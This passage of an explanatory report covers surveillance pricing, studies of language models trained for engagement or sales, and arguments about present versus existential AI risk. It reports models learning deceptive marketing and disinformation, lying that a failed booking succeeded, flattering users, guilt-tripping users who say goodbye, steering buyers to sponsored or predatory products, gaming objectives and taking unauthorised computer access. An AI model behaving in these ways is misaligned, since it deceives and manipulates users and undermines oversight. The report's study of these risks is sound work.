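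When the researchers instead gave the assistant a number and told it to keep the number secret, the estimate rose by only $21 for every $100. The leak came from the way the assistant shopped. Removing the person's occupation, possessions and lifestyle from the conversation barely reduced the leak. No real customers took part, and nobody used the estimates to set a price.

Evidence from observed prices is thinner, and the cases with an identifiable cause mostly involve location:

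- In 2012, researchers found that the office-supply chain Staples charged less online to people within about 20 miles of a rival's shop. People on lower incomes paid more on average, though Staples had not set out to charge them more.
- In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle claims by California prosecutors that it showed people in its car parks different prices from those inside its stores.
- In 2025, a San Francisco reporter changed his browser's location and found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms when he appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest.

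The main measured case of 2026 is ride-hailing fares. In June, Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft charged riders very different fares. Viviani (2026), in *Same rides, different prices*, reports that fares differed even when people ordered the same ride at the same time. This makes changes in demand a less likely explanation, but random tests or promotions could also produce the gaps. To show surveillance pricing, researchers would need to link the gaps to something about the riders, for example by comparing matched pairs of riders.

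Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that New York City's council cited a whistle-blower who said a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. This is testimony rather than a comparison of fares, but if it is accurate, the company was charging people more because they urgently needed to get home.

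Most of the concern is therefore about what sellers are able to do, and nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of how common surveillance pricing is. The FTC acknowledges in its draft that the extent of the practice "is not well understood". In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders says it is not widespread among mainstream retailers but is becoming more common. The lack of observed cases is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because shoppers can't see the prices other people are shown, and a seller can advertise one price while emailing different coupons to different people.

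Better evidence may come from an inquiry that the FTC (2026) announced on 28 October. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names the nine companies that must answer: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. They have 45 days from receiving their orders to describe the data and methods behind their prices. Some must also explain how they set drivers' pay, which may depend on how drivers use their phones or which offers they have accepted before. The inquiry is a study and involves no accusation that any of the companies broke the law.

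### The law in December 2026

American lawmakers have not waited for that evidence. Smalley reports that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already have bans, and other places are following:

| Place | Measure | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Ban | Signed into law in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Council passed it 44–5 on 12 November; awaiting the mayor's signature on 17 November |
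| New York State | Ban | Legislature passed it in June; unsigned in mid-November |
| United States | FTC draft policy requiring disclosure | Published on 19 August; comments closed on 25 September |

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has welcomed the New York City bill. The state bill is less certain, because its supporters fear that Governor Kathy Hochul will weaken it even if she signs it. Legislators left shops free to use electronic shelf labels (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). New York State already has a weaker law, which requires many sellers to display "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data".

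The FTC says Congress has not given it the power to ban personal pricing. Its draft policy statement instead relies on an existing law against unfair or deceptive practices. The commissioners approved the draft 2–0, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The draft says that where customers expect everyone to pay the same, a seller should tell them that a price is personal, how it set the price and what types of data it used. One of the draft's examples is a ride-hailing company that charges someone more because she does not have a competitor's app on her phone. The agency takes no position on whether some personal prices are unfair even when the seller discloses them, and the policy would not be legally binding.

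### Bans or disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that people who know their data affects a price can protect themselves by switching to a private browser, correcting false information or shopping elsewhere. Groundwork Collaborative doubts that New York State's label helps much, because it doesn't show which data was used or whether the price went up or down. The FTC's version would include more of these details, but a stranded traveller with only one ride-hailing app still couldn't do much with them.

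A ban on prices set from personal data would protect people who have no good alternative, and it would probably be popular. In a 2016 survey of 1,233 Dutch adults, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that 72% leaned towards prohibiting such prices online. About 65% found the practice unacceptable even when it was described as a discount, and this share hardly changed with whether they or other people would benefit.

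CCIA's main argument against bans is that personal prices usually work as discounts for price-sensitive customers, many of whom have low incomes. In the second two-buyer market, for example, a ban would shut out the buyer who could pay only $5. The argument holds for such markets, but nobody has shown that they are typical, and the Staples case shows that poorer customers can pay more. Some of the harm comes from weak competition rather than personal data. The ride-hailing study attributes most of riders' losses to the platform's market power, which a ban on using data would leave in place.

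The effect of a ban depends largely on how it treats discounts. New York City's bill exempts "bona fide" and transparent ones, such as loyalty schemes and reductions for students and veterans. A ban with no such exemption would outlaw offers that most people like. But if the exemption is loose, the seller in the first market could set a list price of $10 and send a $3 coupon to the buyer who would pay only $7. The two buyers would pay the same prices as under surveillance pricing, so enforcement officers would have to examine how the seller chose who received the coupon.

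Legislators could also target only the worst cases, by forbidding sellers to raise prices because of an emergency, a bereavement or a dying phone battery. Such a ban would leave most discounts alone, but officials would need access to companies' pricing systems to enforce it. The ban also wouldn't settle the privacy objection, which applies even when a seller uses personal data to offer a lower price.

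## Language models trained to engage or to sell

A language model writes new messages, whereas a ranking algorithm can choose only from posts that people have written, and an ad auction only from ads that advertisers have supplied. If a company trains a language model on likes, sales or users' ratings, the proxy is the same as in a feed, but the model has far more ways to raise it. An auction can find the people most likely to buy a watch case, while a model can also write that the case is silicone, whether or not it is. Training will make such claims more common if they sell more cases.

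Some of the evidence about this comes from simulations without any human users, some from experiments and real products, and some only from lawsuits.

### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the best-known simulation, which tested whether training a model to win customers, votes or likes would make it less honest. "Moloch" is a blogger's name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

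Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, acted as the audience by playing 20 characters. The paper's sample characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

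For each source text, the model wrote two versions, and every character chose one. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways:

- In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing version and trained the model to make texts like the winner more likely.
- In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each character had thought of the two versions.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new source texts per job, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The headline results, with the underlying rates, are:

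| Job | Reported gain | Reported increase in harmful content | Share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 12.5% more populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% |
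| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% |

The increases are relative, so they depend on the starting rate. Disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts per 1,000 to 48. Deceptive marketing rose from about 23 pitches per 1,000 to 26.

Each simulated customer had to buy one of two products, so total sales could not grow. "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model won 56.3% of these contests instead of 50%. That model was trained with rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% increase came from a model trained with text feedback, which won 55.9% of contests. The election figures also combine two models, with the gain in votes coming from Llama and the increases in harmful content from Qwen. Only the social media figures all describe the same trained model.

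Another reason the sales result is weak is that the whole 14.0% increase comes from one of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches. In the other two, it flagged the same number of pitches from the untrained model as from the trained one. The social media result varies much less between checks, with 1.6–1.8% of posts flagged before training and 4.7–4.9% after.

"Disinformation" here means any figure that was not in the source. For example, one post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The disinformation rate in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with training. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and deceptive marketing rose again on average, but encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

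False claims can't explain most of the gains. Llama won about 6 more contests per 100 than it would have against an equal rival, but only 0.3 more of its pitches per 100 were deceptive. Even if each extra deceptive pitch turned a loss into a win, nearly all the improvement would have come from something else, perhaps a livelier style. For Qwen's posts, the extra invented figures could account for at most 3 of the 7.5 additional wins.

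El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The persuasive skill carried over to real readers, but nobody bought anything or was shown to have been deceived. The study shows how training for success can increase false claims, but it does not show harm to users. Its simulated customers also had no way to check a pitch, whereas real customers can return a product that doesn't match its description.

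### Training on users' ratings

Chatbot companies already collect a similar proxy when users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Llama model on such ratings from simulated users. In one task the model had to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, it was telling them the booking had succeeded.

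In another task, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. Most of these users were independent and tended to reward sound advice, but a minority were gullible and rewarded encouragement. The trained model gave harmful encouragement selectively to the gullible users, even when they were only 2% of the total.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gullible, and each user gives a thumbs-up only to the kind of reply they like.

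- Sound advice for everyone earns 980 thumbs-ups.
- Encouragement for everyone earns 20.
- Encouragement for the gullible users and sound advice for the rest earns 1,000.

Training favours the last policy as long as something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups, much as an ad auction can direct a scam to the people most likely to fall for it.

Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, hardly detected the change. The test questions contained no signs of a gullible user. Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations in the booking task, but the model being trained began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

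The researchers designed the gullible users to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but nobody appears to have published a replication on 2026 models. Those models have had more safety training, but they are probably also better at inferring what a user is like.

### The GPT-4o update

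Real users' ratings contributed to a milder failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the new version three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

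OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the new reward and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

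Compared with a simulation, this is better evidence that optimising for user approval can go wrong in a real product. It doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research that found sycophancy in some models before any feedback training, although another researcher could not reproduce this in OpenAI's models. Ratings may therefore amplify sycophancy that models learn from human writing. OpenAI also published no measurement of how the flattery affected users.

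Ratings, like clicks, are a short-term measure. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratings record whether a reply pleased someone at the time but miss slower harms, such as fading skills or neglected friendships. The researchers work at Google, which trains language models. Their paper reviews other people's studies and acknowledges that training is not the only cause of the risks it describes.

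### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people use them longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited how six apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and counted replies that used guilt, teasing hints or other emotional pressure to keep the user there:

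| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% for the five apps other than Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots and Flourish, people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of chats, and more often in long ones.

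De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot built for the study for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it said there was one more thing it wanted to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. With the other four tactics, they stayed for between 42 and 63 seconds.

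Curiosity explained some of the extra time, and anger explained some of the extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and an engagement metric would count those messages as a success.

An extra minute and a half is a small loss of time, but the experiment did not test the effect of hearing such pleas every night. In a final experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company might therefore keep these replies if it rewards long sessions, but remove them if it measures retention over a year.

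The audit also can't show what caused the replies. Three of the apps let users talk to a wide range of characters, and a possessive character may cling to the user because the role calls for it. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues described how Chai had selected its chatbot's replies with a model trained to predict engagement. Yet of the five apps that gave manipulative replies, Chai gave them least often, so training for engagement does not necessarily make a chatbot cling when users say goodbye.

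Lawsuits make graver claims. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a think-tank report, summarises the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of intensive conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. According to the filings, he grew emotionally dependent on it and withdrew from other people. Suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT isolated vulnerable teenagers from their families and validated their suicidal thoughts. They cite chat logs in which it discouraged one user from turning to a parent.

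Such logs are direct evidence of what a chatbot wrote. To blame engagement training for the death, the plaintiffs would also need evidence about how the company trained the model and whether the conversations contributed. CFG itself says that evidence on generative AI is at an earlier stage than research on social media was a decade ago.

### Advertising inside chatbots

ChatGPT began carrying ads in early 2026. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the marketing company SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25–30% of commercial queries. According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August and now allows some health and finance ads.

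OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, they work much like ads beside search results. A greater risk is that a company could instruct the chatbot itself to sell. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this with 2,012 American e-book readers, who each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored" and promoted them in one of five ways:

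| Method of promotion | People who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

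Random choice would have produced 20%, so the persuasion mattered far more than the chat format. The results were similar for all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Playing down the other books seemed to work better than praising the sponsored ones. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly.

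The labels did not clearly help, but the study can't rule out a useful effect. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one.

These figures measure how far the chatbot steered people, not how much it harmed them. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people kept the book at similar rates in all five groups. After learning which books the chatbot had promoted, about 5 percentage points fewer people in the persuasion groups kept theirs.

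A chatbot that steers buyers towards a sponsored product costs them money when that product is more expensive. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested whether 23 models would recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The instructions encouraged the models to favour the sponsor but didn't require it, and 18 of them recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In another test, 71% of GPT-5.1's responses recommended a sponsor that offered predatory loans.

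The customers in these trials were invented, and the results don't show how often companies give such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) closely reproduced the central estimate and found that users can defend themselves by adding a short request. The best of four such requests cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But people have to suspect a problem before they think of adding such a request, and only 22% of those in Salvi and colleagues' unlabelled persuasion group noticed any bias.

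In real sales, however, visits from ChatGPT ads earn shops $0.89 each, compared with $2.45 for visits from Google search ads (Rijo, 2026). This is compatible with the book experiment if ChatGPT does not argue for the advertised products. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) also cites two reviews of earlier trials that found language models about as persuasive as people. A human bookseller told to promote certain titles might also have beaten the search page, but a company can run a chatbot in millions of conversations at once.

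### Testing the claim that developers don't train for time

When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026, it said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. The company has had a financial reason not to, since it pays for the computing power behind every reply, while subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra for longer conversations. Advertising weakens that reason because longer conversations offer more places for ads.

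The statement could also be true without ruling out the problem. Training for the GPT-4o update rewarded approval rather than time spent, and still produced a model that told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's A/B tests track "usage patterns" as well as ratings and side-by-side preferences. As with feeds, choosing versions by such tests can favour those that hold people's attention, even though no reward signal measures time.

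OpenAI could test its claim by training two versions of a model, one with user ratings among the rewards and one without, and publishing how they differ in flattery, conversation length and responses to goodbyes. It could also give a random group of users a year with a version chosen without usage data, then compare their well-being and reliance on the chatbot with other users'.

Outsiders could repeat the goodbye audit on ChatGPT accounts with and without ads. They could also check whether ChatGPT's advice about a product changes once the maker starts advertising. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) has already examined on a large scale who sees the ads. But outsiders can't see the reward signals or assign users to different versions. CFG wants rules for AI to guarantee independent researchers access to company data from the start.

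## Whether AI risk is a present or a future concern

Evidence about feeds, advertisements and chatbots also matters in a wider dispute over which dangers from AI deserve attention now. Some people care most about harm that is already happening, and others about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Under the priority argument, present harms are a reason to set existential risk aside. Under the continuity argument, they are an early and mild example of what may come, and under the accumulation argument, they are a possible cause of it.

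### The priority argument

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. A committee of Britain's House of Lords has also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

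The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is certainly harming people now.
2. Existential risk from AI is speculative.
3. Attention is scarce, so whatever goes to existential risk is lost to present harms.
4. So people should attend to present harms.

Only some of the present harms attributed to engagement optimisation and behavioural prediction are certain. It is undisputed that scammers have taken money from people who saw their ads on Facebook. But leaving Facebook has only a small average effect on people's mood, and a change in someone's political views may not be a harm at all. Researchers are often more certain that a harm exists than of how large it is, and anyone deciding which harms to tackle first needs to know both.

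It was fairer to call AI risk "speculative" in 2023 than it is in late 2026, because researchers now study the relevant behaviour directly in general AI systems. A danger can also be large even when the evidence for it is indirect. In 1950 there had never been a war between nuclear powers, but it was still sensible to worry about one.

The scarcity premise makes a claim about how people and institutions behave, so researchers can test it.

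### Testing for distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

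Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. Each study used some of these questions. If warnings about extinction distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower. These are the main changes after reading about existential risk:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
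|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, and in most of the comparisons concern about immediate harm rose slightly or stayed the same. The exception was in the second study, where people who read about extinction gave ratings 0.42 points lower for how much immediate harms would matter if they happened. The third study included the same question and did not find a fall. Judging from its published *p*-value, a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Participants in the second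 study were half British and each rated one randomly chosen statement per category, while those in the third were American and rated every statement. Either difference might explain the different results, or they could be due to chance, since the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

People were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with, and they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

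That conclusion is sound for individual opinion, but the experiments are a weak test of whether attention is scarce. Participants could give every risk a ten, so the ratings didn't force them to choose between risks. The control group read no headlines, whereas the critics complain that editors run stories about extinction instead of stories about biased software. Reading five headlines in one afternoon also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

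### Research money and lawmakers' time

Funding and parliamentary time are more limited than concern, and the evidence on how they are divided between present and future risks consists of examples. Warnings about extinction became front-page news in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

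The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the priority argument better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with matters related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other international bodies were already working on the wider social harms.

Warnings about AI grew much louder in 2026. In the same year, 47 states settled with Meta over young people's mental health, and several legislatures voted to ban surveillance pricing. So concern about extinction has not prevented action on present harms, but nobody knows how much more lawmakers would have done without it.

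Arvind Narayanan, who analysed Twitter's ranking code, once argued that concern about catastrophic AI risks distracts from present harms, but has since said he was wrong. He thinks this has not happened in public policy, because campaigners on the two issues have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they have been reluctant to work together.

Talking about present harms may even win more support for action on AI than talking about extinction. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as losing a job. However, a single researcher or committee hearing still faces an unavoidable trade-off between present and future harms. For example, a team that spends a year auditing ad delivery can't spend that year testing whether a chatbot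 deceives its developers.

### The size of what is at stake

Even if attention were strictly limited, present harms wouldn't necessarily deserve all of it. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) repeat the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that slightly reducing the probability of a bad enough outcome can be worth a great deal, even if the outcome was already improbable.

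Suppose one programme would certainly save 1,000 lives, and another would cut the chance of human extinction from 1% to 0.99%. With 8 billion people alive, the second programme would save 800,000 lives on average (8 billion × 0.0001), not counting anyone born later. It would match the first programme even if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 8 million.

The weakness of this reply is that its result depends on how far the programme lowers the risk, which is harder to estimate than the risk itself. No one can measure whether a particular research grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in 8 million, does nothing or raises it. With a large enough imagined loss, the same arithmetic could justify almost any expense. The reply is more persuasive when someone has reason to think the risk is substantial, perhaps several per cent, and can identify a measure that would plausibly reduce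 it.

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't seem to have reasoned this way. They rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, although the existential harms included threats to humanity's survival and the immediate ones included losing a job. They may not have taken the existential scenarios literally, or the ten-point scale may have been too narrow to capture the difference.

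### The continuity argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, treats feeds as a warning. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he blamed them for political extremism and asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. In a podcast interview with the World Economic Forum, he put it this way: "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". His argument can be set out in four steps:

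1. Feeds already pursue a proxy, such as clicks, at their users' expense.
2. When a system pursues a flawed proxy, making it more capable makes the result worse.
3. Companies will build much more capable systems and give them flawed proxies too.
4. So those systems may do far more damage than feeds have done.

The audit of Twitter supports a modest version of the first premise, since users said they would have preferred fewer of the political posts that the ranking algorithm showed them. Russell makes the stronger claim that an algorithm can get more clicks by changing people than by learning what they like, because it can make their clicks easier to predict.

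A hypothetical example shows how changing a user's tastes could increase clicks. Suppose a system can show Maya either a football clip or a conspiracy video. She has a 30% chance of clicking on the football clip, which doesn't change her tastes, so her chance of clicking on each of the next ten videos is also 30%. She has only a 20% chance of clicking on the conspiracy video, but being shown it raises her chance of clicking on each of the next ten to 35%. Over all eleven videos, the system can expect an average of 3.7 clicks if it starts with the conspiracy video and 3.3 if it starts with the football clip.

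- Starting with the football clip brings 0.3 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.3 clicks on average.
- Starting with the conspiracy video brings 0.2 + 10 × 0.35 = 3.7.

If the system is trained to maximise Maya's total clicks rather than just her next one, it recommends the conspiracy video instead of football, even though nobody instructed it to change her mind.

The scoring formulas that Twitter and X have published mostly predict how a user will react to the post being scored, rather than how the user will behave later. Reinforcement learning can reward a system for later results, and Facebook engineers have described using it to choose notifications. A/B tests can produce a similar effect even if the software makes no long-term predictions, provided a company keeps whichever version brings people back over several weeks.

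It is much less clear whether feeds do this to people. CITRIS, a University of California research centre, describes work by a Berkeley team, including Russell, which found that certain recommenders try to shift users' preferences, beliefs and moods. In the interview, Russell said his account came from mathematical models, and that the evidence from real platforms was suggestive but not conclusive because the companies keep the data to themselves.

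The trial on X showed that a ranked feed can change people's opinions and the accounts they follow. It did not measure whether those people became more predictable, which is what distinguishes Russell's claim from ordinary influence. Learning what someone already likes is also easier than changing it, and the sleep campaign on the Chinese video platform seems to have raised viewing by learning what viewers already liked.

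The second premise has more support. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports a study of the platform X in which the feed drifted further from what users said they valued as the algorithm got better at reading their behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence for specification gaming, or meeting an objective as written without achieving its purpose. In one case, OpenAI rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

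Hadshar also cites a study in which more capable programs strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones when the stated goal was faulty. The change was sometimes sudden, so good behaviour in one generation of a system may not predict good behaviour in the next.

But greater capability makes things worse only if the proxy doesn't improve. A better model could also predict which posts a user would say were worth her time, and a company could rank posts by that prediction instead. Russell himself doesn't conclude that capable AI has to be harmful. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), he wants machines to try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, so that they look to people for guidance.

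### From a ranking formula to an agent that plans

Hadshar divides one common argument for existential risk into four claims: some AI systems will be capable enough to threaten humanity, some of those will have goals that conflict with ours, some of these will seek power to achieve their goals, and people will permanently lose control as a result. Evidence from feeds is relevant mainly to the second claim, and it shows only that a proxy can differ from what people want, not that the difference would be extreme.

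A ranking formula scores posts and can't rent a server, copy itself or argue against being replaced. When Meta made its emergency changes around the 2020 election, nothing in the software resisted them. Russell points out that a profitable algorithm does have a kind of protection, because a company that earns billions from it is reluctant to change it. That resistance comes from people, whom a court or regulator can overrule.

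An agent that plans has many more ways to reach its goal than a feed does. More money, more computing power and not being switched off would help it with almost any goal, so researchers expect some capable agents to seek these things even if nobody asked them to. In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned system seeking power in this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents of unauthorised computer access by its models partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. These incidents are better evidence about planning agents than any study of a feed could be, though the models were being tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

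### The objection from owners' intent

Critics of the continuity argument can also deny that feeds are misaligned. In slides for an AI safety workshop, Franklin (2022) observed that the algorithms "are doing what they were designed to do", which is to make money for their owners by keeping people online. On this view, the problem is the owners' incentives, and better control over the software would only help the owners get more of what they already want.

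Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish several senses in which researchers call a system aligned. It may reliably do what its developers intend, avoid making harmful social trends worse, or avoid steering the world towards results that people don't want, with takeover as the extreme case. A feed can do what its developers intend and still make harmful social trends worse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) uses "misalignment" in the social sense, for the gap between predicting behaviour well and serving human goals.

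Some of the cases in earlier sections are problems of incentives, and others are systems doing what their owners did not want. Meta's handling of scam ads belongs to the first group, because stopping more of them would have cost it revenue. The Chinese platform's sleep campaign and OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o are real but mild examples of the second. The campaign raised the late-night viewing it was meant to reduce, and OpenAI did not want the model to be flattering. These two cases support the continuity argument better than the much more famous addictive feed does.

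The objection about owners' intent doesn't rule out another link between present and future harms. A company that accepts a known harm because fixing it would cost money might release a dangerous model for the same reason. The comparison isn't exact, since scam ads earn Meta money while an AI takeover would ruin the company that caused it, which gives owners a reason for caution that they lack with ads. That reason weakens if each company believes a rival will build the system anyway, because holding back would then cost it the profits without removing the danger.

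### The accumulation argument

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord usually describe an existential catastrophe as one decisive event, such as the escape of a superintelligent machine. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes another route, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

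Her main example is set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe official announcements riot instead of cooperating. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems would have ended civilisation on its own.

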